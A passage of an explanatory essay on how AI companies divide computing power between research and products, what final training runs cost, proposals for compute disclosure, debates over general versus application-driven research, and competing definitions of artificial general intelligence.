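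Anthropic is raising money on a similar scale. Its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives an expected price of $70 to $78 a share. At the midpoint, the company would receive about $59 billion before fees, enough to pay for about a year and a half of compute at the third-quarter rate.

### OpenAI and the other large developers

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute and $1.8 billion on inference in 2024. The estimate relies on documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so the last quarter is a projection. The documents listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, but the research figure was one year's share of a cost that OpenAI was spreading over "multiple years". Epoch AI guessed two years and counted $2 billion for research. If the cost was spread over three years, the R&D total would be $6 billion.

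The inference figure presumably leaves out what Microsoft spent to run OpenAI's models in its own products, such as Copilot. If so, serving customers took up a larger share of all computing done with OpenAI's models than estimated.

OpenAI's audited accounts have since come out and show R&D expenses of $7.81 billion in 2024 and $19.18 billion in 2025, according to the journalist Ed Zitron in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*. These are much larger than any estimate of R&D compute, probably because they include researchers' pay. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft, its main cloud provider, are a closer measure of compute. In 2025 it paid Microsoft $10.59 billion under R&D and $6.05 billion under "cost of revenue", a split of about 64% to 36%.

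Epoch AI's own estimate in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) is more even, with OpenAI's 2025 compute split roughly equally between R&D and inference. Sacra puts OpenAI's 2025 inference costs at $8.4 billion, which would be about half of the $17.2 billion that OpenAI paid Microsoft in total. The difference may be due to accounting. For example, OpenAI recorded another $527 million of its payments to Microsoft as sales and marketing, and some of that could be the cost of serving free ChatGPT users.

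Two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, had to disclose their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. The table shows R&D compute as a share of R&D and inference compute combined, except in Anthropic's 2026 row, where it is a share of total compute and infrastructure expense.

| Company and period | R&D share | Where the figures come from |
|---|---|---|
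| OpenAI, 2024 | About 74% | Investor documents, analysed by Epoch AI |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About 50% to 64% | Epoch AI's estimate; payments to Microsoft |
| Anthropic, 2025 | About 60% | Press reports, analysed by Epoch AI |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | More than half | Securities filing, reported by Downing |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | About 79% | Listing documents, analysed by Epoch AI |
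| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | About 95% | Listing documents, analysed by Epoch AI |

R&D took about half or more of the compute in every case. The share depends on how much compute a company's products use, so a high share doesn't mean the company is more devoted to research. Z.ai's revenue in the first half of 2025 was only $27 million, so it had few customers to serve. OpenAI's R&D spending more than doubled between 2024 and 2025, but R&D's share of its compute fell because its products grew even faster.

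Google and Meta are harder to assess because Epoch AI gives no breakdown of their computing power between R&D and inference. It does estimate each laboratory's total capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing power. Its median estimates for the end of 2025 are 1.74 million for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic and just under 1 million for Meta Superintelligence Labs. The figure for DeepMind could be anywhere from about 1 million to 2.5 million, because outsiders don't know how Google divides its chips between DeepMind, cloud customers and its other AI services.

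Epoch AI finds that users other than these laboratories have much of the world's AI compute, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's capacity has probably been growing faster than the total.

### What a final training run costs

The *final training run* produces the model that a company releases. Before it, the company runs many smaller experiments, generates data and trains models that it never releases. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that final runs accounted for 9.6% of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024. The share was 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, over periods that mostly fell in 2025.

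For most models, the researchers start from an estimate of how many arithmetic operations the training took and convert it into dollars:

cost = operations ÷ (peak speed × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Peak speed is how many operations a chip can do per second at most, and 3,600 is the number of seconds in an hour. Utilization is the fraction of peak speed the chip achieves in practice. It is well below one because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips.

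Epoch AI estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-4o took between 1 × 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵ operations. An Nvidia H100 chip can do about 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, or about 8.9 × 10¹⁷ an hour at 25% utilization. If the training took 2 × 10²⁵ operations, it would need about 22.5 million chip-hours, which would cost about $45 million at $2 an hour.

Halving the assumed utilization doubles the estimated cost. Denain and Wu use a range of 15% to 35% for pretraining at the two Chinese companies, so the example costs $75 million at the low end of utilization and $32 million at the high end. Utilization is more uncertain for reinforcement learning, in which the model spends much of its time generating attempts and the chips are less busy. For that stage, they give 5% to 20% in the main text but 1% to 10% in the appendix.

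Epoch AI estimated the cost of GPT-4.5 from the number of chips, how long they ran and their hourly price, because it had better evidence about the data center than about the number of operations. It assumed 40,000 to 100,000 chips running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. With 60,000 chips running for 120 days at $2 per chip-hour, the run would have used about 173 million chip-hours and cost about $346 million.

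OpenAI's 9.6% share for final runs comes to about $480 million, so GPT-4.5 probably accounts for most of it. If every assumption about GPT-4.5 were at the top of its range, its run would have cost almost $1.2 billion and the share would rise to about a quarter.

MiniMax's figure also depends heavily on a single model, the video generator Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%, though this is somewhat too low because the R&D total still includes whatever the company spent developing them.

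These figures are all shares of spending. Experiments use chips less efficiently than final training runs do, because jobs fail and machines sit idle while someone debugs the code. Final runs therefore probably account for a larger share of the computation than of the spending.

Denain and Wu also asked whether companies behind the leaders can skip some of the exploration by reading papers, hearing rumors or training on the answers of a rival's model. If so, they should spend a larger share on final runs. MiniMax seems to fit this pattern, and Anthropic has said that MiniMax extracted over 13 million exchanges from Claude. But Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's. The question remains open because the data cover three companies and have wide margins of error.

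How AI companies split their computing power bears on Bush's argument that companies would neglect basic research. A company has less reason to pay for a discovery if its rivals can soon copy it. Yet OpenAI spent roughly $4.5 billion in 2024 on R&D compute outside the final training runs. This spending weakens Bush's argument to the extent that it paid for general research, but the accounts don't show how much of it did.

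### Why R&D is a wider category than foundational research

R&D compute is a loose upper limit on the compute used for foundational work. At OpenAI in 2024, that limit was about three quarters of the company's compute, but the figures don't establish a minimum.

Some of the rest is plainly foundational, such as a series of small runs to find out how a new network design behaves as models grow. Other work is close to applied research, such as training a model to keep its replies short in a phone app or to work with one large customer's software. Accountants would probably count both kinds as R&D.

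Data generation can be either research or product work. A company may have a model write millions of worked proofs to improve its reasoning in general, or millions of imitation customer-service calls to improve one product. Unreleased models are also hard to classify, because one could be a deliberate experiment and another an intended product that turned out badly. Some R&D doesn't involve language models at all. The final runs that Epoch AI counted include the video generators Sora Turbo, from OpenAI, and Hailuo 02.

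The final training run is hard to classify as research or product work, too. It produces the model that the company will sell, but it is also the largest test of whether ideas from small experiments still work at full size. In Stokes's terms, it could belong in Edison's box or Pasteur's, depending on whether anyone studies the result.

Some compute outside the R&D category also has research value. When a company trains a model on its customers' conversations, the compute that produced those conversations both served customers and helped improve the model.

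### What companies would have to disclose

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies regularly report how they allocate compute, and includes a snapshot of Anthropic's own allocation. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), the snapshot shows that safety work used about 6% of R&D compute in the week of July 13 to 20, and research driven by AI systems used about 12%.

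Neither percentage measures foundational research. Safety work can include both general studies of how models deceive people and filters for a single product. The 12% reflects who did the work rather than its purpose, and the same AI agent could run a scaling experiment and tune a shopping assistant. The figure may also soon be out of date, since Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that spending on coding agents by OpenAI's researchers was doubling roughly every month.

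*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) contains the most detailed proposal for disclosure, under which companies would log every job that runs on their chips. For each R&D job, the log would record the job's owner, the chips and hours it used, its code and datasets, and any other jobs it started. The company would convert the hours to a common unit, sort the jobs into categories with help from AI and human reviewers, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. It would also describe a random sample of projects, and an outside auditor would check the results.

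Dean and Larsen designed this system to verify a slowdown in AI development, so it mainly separates work that makes models more capable from work that doesn't. Finding a better training method for all models and training one model on tax forms would both count as "capabilities" work. To separate foundational from applied research, the log would need at least two more entries, one for the work's purpose and one for its stage (small experiment, data generation, final run, or a model that the company later dropped).

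Each job's purpose would need two yes-or-no answers, as in Stokes's table, one for whether it seeks fundamental understanding and one for whether it aims at practical use. A single label would misdescribe jobs that do both, such as the NVIDIA team's midtraining for coding agents.

Companies would also have reasons to slant their answers. Dean and Larsen worry that firms could misclassify jobs or move them to computers outside the reporting system, and argue that stronger auditing could hold the error to about 6%. That may be optimistic for this purpose, because an auditor can check how many chips a job used but can't easily check whether the researchers hoped to learn something general. A company that wants to look scientific could say they did for nearly every job. Outsiders would probably learn more from descriptions of randomly chosen projects than from the totals.

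### How the companies organize their researchers

These companies spend more on computing power than on staff. According to Epoch AI's breakdown, R&D compute accounted for 45% of MiniMax's expenses in the first nine months of 2025, and staff for about 15%. At Z.ai, the shares were 59% and 23% in the first half of that year. But researchers decide which experiments to run, so the way a company groups its researchers affects how it uses its computing power.

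Meta has separated long-term research from products more openly than most AI companies. In August 2025 it divided its new Meta Superintelligence Labs into four groups. TBD Lab trained the largest models, and FAIR, a fundamental research laboratory founded in 2013, kept the longer-term work. The other two groups handled products and infrastructure. Meta planned for TBD Lab to try promising ideas from FAIR in its large training runs, which is close to the linear model.

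Two months later Meta cut about 600 jobs from the organization. The cuts affected FAIR and the product and infrastructure groups, but not TBD Lab, which was building Meta's next general model. Much of TBD Lab's work would count as foundational in the sense used here. Since Meta protected that work and cut product jobs, the common account that products pushed out science is only partly right, though research without a place in the next model did lose ground. Yann LeCun, who had founded FAIR, left soon afterwards to start a company that pursues an alternative to LLMs.

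The Information reported that Google had created a "strike team" to improve its coding models. The team's work starts with a product in which Google has strong competitors, but it may also improve Google's general models, because developers now train such models partly on code and agents' work.

Microsoft set up a research group in November 2025 under Mustafa Suleyman, the head of its consumer AI business. The company called it a superintelligence team, which suggests very long-term research, but Suleyman chose medical diagnosis as one of its first goals. If the team learns something general about reasoning along the way, its work will belong in Pasteur's box. Otherwise, Stokes would have grouped a good diagnostic system with Edison's light bulb.

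## Arguments over the right balance between foundations and uses

Meta protected its largest training runs, and Microsoft began its superintelligence research with medical diagnosis. Both companies were betting on where progress comes from, and researchers disagree about such bets. Some expect general methods to overtake anything built for a single use, while others think real uses are a better source of new ideas. Some think the field should stop aiming at AGI, and some think it has put too much into LLMs. One person could easily hold the last three views together.

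### General methods first

The best-known case for general methods is *The Bitter Lesson*, a two-page essay by Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning. Sutton (2019) concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods that exploit computing power are the most effective in the end, "by a large margin". He attributes this to the falling price of computation. Researchers usually plan a project as if their computing power were fixed, so the obvious way to do better is to build human knowledge of the problem into the program. But far more computing power soon becomes available, and the built-in knowledge then gets in the way because it makes the program more complicated and harder to scale up.

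In 1997 a chess program beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, mainly by searching enormous numbers of moves. This dismayed researchers who had spent years encoding how people understand chess. Much the same happened in Go twenty years later, with programs that also learned by playing against themselves. In a US government speech recognition competition in the 1970s, entrants that relied on knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract lost to statistical methods that did much more computation.

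Sutton grants that building in knowledge "always helps in the short term", so a specialized system that beats a general one today is not a counterexample to his claim. A counterexample would have to stay ahead as computing became cheaper, and Sutton doesn't say for how long, which makes the claim hard to refute.

Protein design provides a recent test. Researchers have mostly used models trained specifically on proteins, and OpenAI once built one. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new GPT-4b micro model optimizes proteins for longevity research* describes its training on protein sequences from various species and data about how proteins interact. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published in November 2026, reports that the company's general models can now design proteins by reasoning and writing code.

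In one laboratory experiment, GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins meant to bind to five targets. For one target, it proposed how the small protein and its target might interact, then wrote and ran code to explore shapes that would support that interaction. Specialized models then supplied amino-acid sequences for the shapes and selected which candidates to test. The protein company Onava made 322 of them, and 35 (10.9%) bound their targets, according to oaoage's Japanese summary, *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026). One target accounted for 18 of the 35, and another for only one.

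凤凰网's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, compares the 10.9% success rate with the 19% reported in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialized model. In a second experiment, GPT-6.2 rewrote the binding loops of six small antibodies, and 128 of the 182 new versions (70%) still bound their target. That task was probably easier, because the original antibodies already worked.

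The table adds the main results from tests run only on computers.

| Task | OpenAI's general models | Specialized model |
|---|---|---|
| Small binding proteins, in the laboratory | 10.9%, with specialized models' help | 19% (RFdiffusion, separate experiment) |
| Building a protein around a fixed feature | 43.7% (unreleased internal model) | 27.8% (RFdiffusion) |
| Designing a protein with a given overall fold | 18.9% | 17.1% (Proteina) |
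| Fitting small molecules to proteins | 93% (GPT-6.2) | 50% (DiffDock-L) |

GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion at building proteins around a fixed feature, so only the internal model led on that task. The general models were also weak at predicting a protein's whole structure from its sequence, and they may have memorized parts of some tests.

These results mostly support Sutton, but they differ from his chess example. RFdiffusion is a neural network that learned from known protein structures, so it's closer to the methods that won in Sutton's history than to those that lost. Specialized models can also improve with scale. Larger versions of OpenAI's earlier protein model, trained on more data, were predictably better. Unlike Sutton's examples, the GPT-6 results suggest that a model trained on nearly everything can overtake one trained on a single subject, at least on some tasks.

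Sutton's essay is also hard to apply to LLMs, because it is consistent with two opposing views of them. He wanted AI that can "discover like we can" rather than AI that contains what people have already discovered. LLMs learn mostly from text that people wrote, so a critic can say they contain our discoveries. A defender can answer that nobody built those discoveries in by hand, and that the models learned them through a general method and a great deal of computation.

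The more practical objection is that some projects lack data rather than computing power. Labeled satellite images and records of rare diseases don't necessarily become more plentiful as chips get cheaper. Hospitals and forestry agencies also need systems that work this year, when knowledge of the problem still helps.

### More weight for uses

In *Application-Driven Innovation in Machine Learning*, Rolnick, Aspuru-Guzik and colleagues (2024) argue for starting research from real-world problems. They contrast this with "methods-driven" research, in which researchers design an algorithm to be as general as possible and judge it by a few standard scores on a few benchmark datasets. Three of these benchmarks were cited 26,000 times in 2023. Rolnick and colleagues want methods-driven research to continue, but think the field is wrong to treat it as the only kind that counts.

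Methods that do well on standard tests often disappoint in practice. In many tasks involving satellite images, random forests, which combine the votes of many simple decision trees, work better than Vision Transformers, a much-admired neural network design. Standard scores also don't show whether a model meets its users' needs. Mapping land cover and identifying animals in photographs both count as "image classification" on a benchmark, but a land-cover model has to run efficiently over huge areas, and ecologists counting animals need to know how uncertain each identification is.

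Even the usual way of testing a model can give misleading results. If researchers train a model on forest plots scattered across a country and test it on other plots chosen at random, many test plots will be close to training plots. The score will then overstate how well the model would map a region with no plots. Researchers can avoid this by holding back whole regions for the test. This lesson came from practical work but applies wherever neighboring data points resemble each other, so it belongs in Pasteur's quadrant.

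Rolnick and colleagues' best example is the Fourier Neural Operator, a method for solving the equations of fluid flow. Researchers have since used it to sharpen coarse climate data and to predict the properties of materials. They suggest it transferred because real problems may have more in common with each other than with artificial benchmarks. Another example is iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs that began with a biodiversity problem. It became a popular test of learning from lopsided data, in which a few categories have many examples and most have few.

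These examples were selected from the successes, so they can't show whether application-driven research produces general methods more often than other research does. That would require counting the failures of both. None of the main examples is an LLM. A general model that writes code could perhaps choose a random forest for the satellite images by itself, which would weaken the case for specialists in algorithms but not for people who understand the problem.

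Rolnick and colleagues also complain about how the field reviews this research. Reviewers ask for results on familiar benchmarks even when those don't fit the problem, or dismiss whole fields such as agriculture as niche. They call a method "too simple" when it beats a complicated one, and some reason that if it worked so well, "someone must have done it before". Software that matches papers to reviewers by keyword also makes mistakes, because "forests" can mean trees or an algorithm.

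Hiring committees may count papers, which disadvantages researchers who spent a year collecting data or winning a community's trust. Many senior researchers who do applied work took it up only after they had secure jobs. Most courses teach algorithms apart from their uses, as a sequence in which each method beats the last. Student competitions supply clean data and a ready-made question, so students get little practice turning a messy problem into one a computer can handle.

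Rolnick and colleagues give no rejection rates to support the complaint about reviewing, which rests on the experience of eleven researchers. The complaint can't hold for computer science as a whole, because about three quarters of the AI papers at leading software engineering conferences apply or adapt AI. It is more plausible for general machine-learning conferences. Rolnick and colleagues see some progress even there, such as a separate track for datasets and benchmarks at NeurIPS, but they worry that special tracks and workshops will keep useful ideas away from everyone else.

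In *Position*, Hartman, Ong and colleagues (2025) argue that starting from a use isn't enough, because researchers can misread the needs of the people affected. They propose that a project begin by building a team across disciplines and studying those people. The team would then choose methods and measures of success that suit the setting, and test the system in stages before wide use. In one of their examples, researchers developed a framework for aligning LLMs with the AI principles of public broadcasters, who must keep human oversight and editorial judgment when they use AI.

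Working this way is slow. Developers now release new models every few months, so a careful study may describe a model that its users have already replaced. The team's findings about the users should stay relevant for longer.

### The case against AGI as a goal

Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* that having AGI as the field's guiding goal makes it harder to choose good goals. They describe six "traps" that talk of AGI makes worse, but take no position on whether AGI is possible.

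The *illusion of consensus* arises when people use the same word and wrongly assume they want the same thing. OpenAI's launch of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 is a good example. Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, recounts that the company's president, Greg Brockman, called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept", then ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era". Someone who heard only the ending might reasonably think the company had passed a defined threshold.

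This vagueness leads to the trap that Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call *supercharging bad science*. If nobody has defined success, almost any result can look like progress. As an example, they cite a claim that a model showed "imagination" because it could link objects to a wider visual context. They also object that researchers explore freely and then present what they find as if they had been testing a hypothesis all along.

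*Presuming value-neutrality* means treating a choice about values as a purely technical one. Any definition of intelligence gives more weight to some abilities than others, and people with different aims will favor different ones. Mathematical definitions of "universal intelligence" tend to hide that choice.

In a *goal lottery*, researchers adopt a goal because of luck or incentives rather than its merits. The field neglected neural networks for decades while companies invested heavily in expert systems, and neural networks revived partly because suitable chips became available. OpenAI's definition of AGI, which refers to outperforming humans at "most economically valuable work", is a current example, because a goal can be profitable yet have little scientific or social merit. Chasing the top score on a popular benchmark is another.

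Developers build up *generality debt* when calling a system general lets them put off deciding what it is for and how to test it, much as programmers build up debt when they write quick code and leave the problems for later. An engineer can test a bridge under normal loads, but a system meant for every task has no normal conditions to test it under. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues list eight meanings of generality, from handling many tasks to handling unfamiliar data.

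The last trap is *normalized exclusion*. Developers promise systems that will serve everyone, but they exclude most communities and many academic disciplines from setting the goals. The cost of computing also shuts out most universities. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite press reports that an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft tied AGI to systems able to generate at least $100 billion in profits. Few people outside the companies would have chosen that definition.

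They recommend that the field pursue many specific goals and involve more people in choosing them. In practice, the field would spread its computing power more evenly across different aims and approaches.

The paper responds to the opposing view that researchers should keep AGI as a goal and define it better. One proposal defines levels of AGI, similar to the car industry's levels of self-driving. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues concede that such work avoids some of the traps, and that they can't rule out a version that avoids the rest. But they think people want AGI as a goal largely because they hope it will give the whole field one vision, which conflicts with having many goals. They also doubt that careful definitions can overcome the hype already attached to the term. If the field must have a single goal, they suggest supporting and benefiting human beings.

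That suggestion is at least as vague as AGI. People disagree about what benefits them, and a company could claim to be pursuing that goal as easily as it claims to be building AGI. The paper makes a stronger case that AGI is vague than that it causes the problems the paper describes. Researchers also chase benchmark scores and neglect outside experts in fields where nobody mentions AGI, and the paper doesn't measure how much worse AGI makes either habit. Vague, ambitious aims can also lead to specific, useful work. For example, researchers concerned about future AI taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, and that work helped make chat assistants possible.

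Dropping AGI as a goal wouldn't necessarily move effort from foundations to uses. Someone who wants to know why large networks learn, or how to train them more cheaply, can do the same research without using the term "AGI".

### The charge that language models crowd out other research

François Chollet, who created the ARC tests of reasoning on unfamiliar puzzles, wants AGI but thinks enthusiasm for LLMs delayed it. Afifi-Sabet (2026), in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*, quotes him as saying that "OpenAI basically set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years". The remark circulated again in October 2026 but dates from 2024, as Voss notes in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (2026).

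The charge holds only if LLMs have drawn people and money away from other approaches, and if one of those approaches was likely to reach AGI sooner. The evidence for the first condition is mixed. Almost 19% of papers at five leading AI conferences had a language-model keyword in 2025, so research on other subjects continues. But computing power is much more concentrated than papers, and an approach that needs a large training run may never get one. Secrecy makes this worse because outsiders can't build on results that companies don't share.

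In a podcast discussion reported in 张's *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, Charlie O'Neill, who leads model training at the company Baseten, described how DeepMind hoped to solve intelligence through games while Alec Radford at OpenAI tried predicting the next token of large amounts of text. O'Neill thinks Radford's idea was a leap of human intuition that no optimization process would have produced. His account supports pursuing several approaches at once, since a field that worked only on games might have missed LLMs.

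In the same discussion, John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who led the human-feedback work behind ChatGPT, worried that many open models now learn from Claude's output and have all come to write like it. This concentration is narrower than the one Chollet complained of, since it reduces variety even among LLMs.

Schulman has also criticized the focus on chat. daily.dev's *ChatGPT co-inventor says chat models were never going to get us to*, from September 2026, paraphrases him as arguing that conversational skill is different from general intelligence, and that more training for chat doesn't produce general intelligence. His own words on the podcast, in Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, were about new models in general. He describes a cycle in which people greet each new model with "This is it. This is AGI", and then "it starts to feel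 dumb after a month or so". He blames weak judgment and models' inability to check their own work well enough. He says a model can write far more code than a person without making a researcher a hundred times more productive.

Schulman is not an ally of Chollet. Training a model to chat is only one use of an LLM, and the agents that developers now train by reinforcement learning are also LLMs. On the same podcast, Schulman said AI might surpass the best human experts at all mental work done on a computer in perhaps three or four years, which would be 2029 or 2030. If LLMs get there on that schedule, the delay of five to ten years that Chollet claims would mean some other approach could have got there between 2019 and 2025, which is very hard to believe of anything researchers were working on at the time. Chollet's figure makes sense only if LLMs are much further from AGI than Schulman thinks,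 or will never reach it.

LLMs' achievements since 2024 also count against the charge that they are a detour. Agents now work for days on loosely specified engineering problems, and a general model has beaten specialized ones at some protein tasks.

This reply doesn't fully answer Chollet, because success on one path can't show how another would have gone. Beren Millidge, the chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, told Patel that people keep expecting enormous effects once AI can solve hard maths problems or win at chess, but that the effects turn out smaller when it does. He could imagine models becoming extremely good at everything people test but still falling short elsewhere, though he thought this unlikely.

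### Universities and companies

If companies have most of the computing power, universities have to decide what to do without it. Academic researchers, many of them students, sometimes come in despair to Colin Raffel, who runs a university machine-learning laboratory, because someone in industry has told them their research is irrelevant. In *Academic Research Does Not Exist To Serve Industry*, Raffel (2026) accepts part of this criticism. Methods that help small models often stop helping large ones, a problem for which he cites Sutton's lesson as the usual statement. But most researchers and practitioners work at a small scale, so methods that help there are useful to many people. Getting the same performance for less money is also worthwhile, and tight budgets sometimes force people to invent methods that also work for large models.

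He mainly objects to the assumption that research matters only if a company can use it. His laboratory deliberately chose some projects that companies would not want. One was meant to let scattered communities build powerful models together, without a central corporation. More recently he has worked on the risks of AI, and he says this work often runs directly against companies' interests.

Raffel also provides the best evidence against relying on small-scale work. About five years ago, he and his colleagues tried many published improvements to the transformer in a new implementation, and most gave no benefit. Two of the improvements that did help have lasted, including mixture-of-experts designs, in which only part of the network runs for each token. Fragile results are a more serious problem in research on risk than in attempts to make a model slightly better, because a danger found in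 a small model might be absent from the large ones people use, or the other way round.

The Brookings essay on industry's influence, written when ChatGPT was new, argues instead that universities must be able to take part in the most advanced research, because companies will otherwise neglect work that serves the public but earns little. By 2020, companies were hiring nearly 70% of new AI PhDs, up from 21% in 2004. In 2021, their image-recognition models were on average 29 times larger than academic ones. Canada's national computing service could meet only about 20% of academics' demand for the chips used in machine learning.

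Brookings proposes public computing and data for researchers, grants that help universities match industry salaries, and easier immigration for AI specialists. It also calls for a more diverse workforce, arguing that different people study different problems. In one study, women scientists produced more patents focused on women's health.

The planned US computing resource for researchers was to cost $2.6 billion over six years. Anthropic would spend that much in less than four weeks at its rate of spending in the third quarter of 2026. Public money on this scale could pay for much of the research Raffel describes, but it is now far too little to let universities compete at training the largest models.

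Brookings' proposal for outside audits has held up better, because auditors need access to a company's model more than the means to build their own. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini, then at a university, and Timnit Gebru, then at Microsoft, showed that commercial facial-recognition systems had racial and gender bias, and they didn't have to train a rival system to do it. But auditors have to stay independent of the companies they study, which is difficult in a field with so much corporate money. The MIT project behind the Brookings essay receives grants from Microsoft and IBM, among others.

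## What counts as artificial general intelligence

Whether research on LLMs leads to AGI depends partly on what AGI means, and one system could meet some of the main definitions but not others. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) traces the term to a 1997 article on military technology by Mark Gubrud. He meant systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed and can replace human intelligence in almost any industrial or military operation. Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel later popularized the term among computer scientists, using it for machines that can do the cognitive tasks people typically do. Their definition doesn't specify which tasks or which people, and later definitions differ on both.

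### Five definitions

OpenAI's 2018 charter gives the best-known economic definition, describing AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition depends on what a system can do, regardless of how it works internally, and economic value offers a possible way to measure that. But the charter doesn't specify whether "most" refers to occupations, hours or wages, or whether physical work counts. Morris and colleagues suspect that physical work is excluded, because OpenAI closed its robotics division in 2021. They also point out that some abilities, such as emotional intelligence, have no clear price, and that a capable system might never earn anything for legal or social reasons.

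OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* gives a second definition, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", with no mention of work or autonomy. A system that answered every question brilliantly but never acted on its own might meet this definition but not the charter's.

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind prefer a scale to a single threshold. They rate a system on how well it performs and how broad its abilities are. A narrow system handles a clearly defined set of tasks, while a general one handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. They compare a system's performance with that of adults who have the relevant skill, so if the task is writing English, they compare it only with people fluent in English.

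| Level | Performance needed on most tasks |
|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human |

On this scale, the chess computer Deep Blue was exceptional but narrow. ChatGPT in 2023 was an "Emerging AGI" because it was competent at short essays and simple code but not at most other things. Morris and colleagues think "Competent AGI" fits most earlier definitions, and it is closest to the rough idea of AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work. They place OpenAI's charter definition two levels higher, at "Exceptional". Autonomy has a separate scale because someone could build an AGI and use it only as a tool.

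Morris and colleagues' framework defines levels but doesn't list the tasks for testing them or say what share of the tasks a system must pass. They expect a very high share, though probably short of 100% because people's abilities are uneven too. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) tries to fill part of this gap with a list of human cognitive abilities, but finds that existing tests still don't cover the full breadth of human cognition and lack solid comparisons with human performance. Without broader tests and better human comparisons, it is hard to check a claim that a system has reached level 2.

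Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, do specify the abilities. Their AGI can "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They took the parts of that adult's mind from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from about a century of statistical work on ability tests. There are ten broad abilities, each worth up to 10 points, and the total is simply their sum:

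AGI score = s₁ + s₂ + … + s₁₀, with each s between 0 and 10

A score of 100 means AGI.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
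| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Each ability is divided into parts that are scored separately. For reasoning, GPT-5 earned full marks on deduction, planning and understanding other people's beliefs, half marks on induction, and no marks on working out an unstated rule from feedback. To test memory storage, someone might show the model a draft novel and ask the next day how it ended. The tests leave out physical skills. They also leave out economic value, since Hendrycks and colleagues reason that a narrow product such as the iPhone can earn billions without being intelligent.

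They warn that the total can mislead. A system with full marks everywhere except a zero for memory storage would score 90 and still have a kind of amnesia. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, asks whether such a system should be called generally intelligent, and *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) also objects to a plain average. Multiplying the ten scores and taking the tenth root instead would give GPT-5 a total of 0 rather than 57, because it scored zero for memory storage.

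This objection matters less for the definition itself, because a system reaches 100 only with full marks in all ten abilities, however an evaluator weights them. The weights do affect how far away a system seems to be, so a score of 57 doesn't mean it is a little over halfway there. A bigger problem with the threshold is that many people would score below it. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that 100 describes someone highly proficient across all the tests, not a typical person with a degree.

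Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as a system's "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks". Measuring it requires accounting for what the system knew at the start (its priors), how much experience it had, and how far the tasks differ from that experience. By this definition, if two programs start with the same built-in knowledge and reach the same skill at an unfamiliar game, one after a hundred rounds and the other after a million, the first is more intelligent. Chollet argues that tests of skill don't measure intelligence, because a developer with unlimited training data can produce high skill at any number of tasks in a system that barely generalizes.

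On this view, an AGI would learn new skills about as efficiently as a person does. A list of achievements could not establish that by itself, because an evaluator would also need to know how much prior knowledge and training produced them. This is difficult to determine for an LLM because its developers seldom publish their training data. It is also difficult for people, since nobody knows quite how to measure what evolution built in.

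In *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, Bennett (2025) objects that Chollet rates software in isolation. Bennett writes success as f₃(f₂(f₁)), where f₁ is the software, f₂ the hardware that runs it, and f₃ the environment, including the people who decide whether it succeeded. Changing f₂ or f₃ can change the result without changing f₁. A program that drives a car safely on a fast computer may crash it on a slow one, so there is little point in making claims about the program alone.

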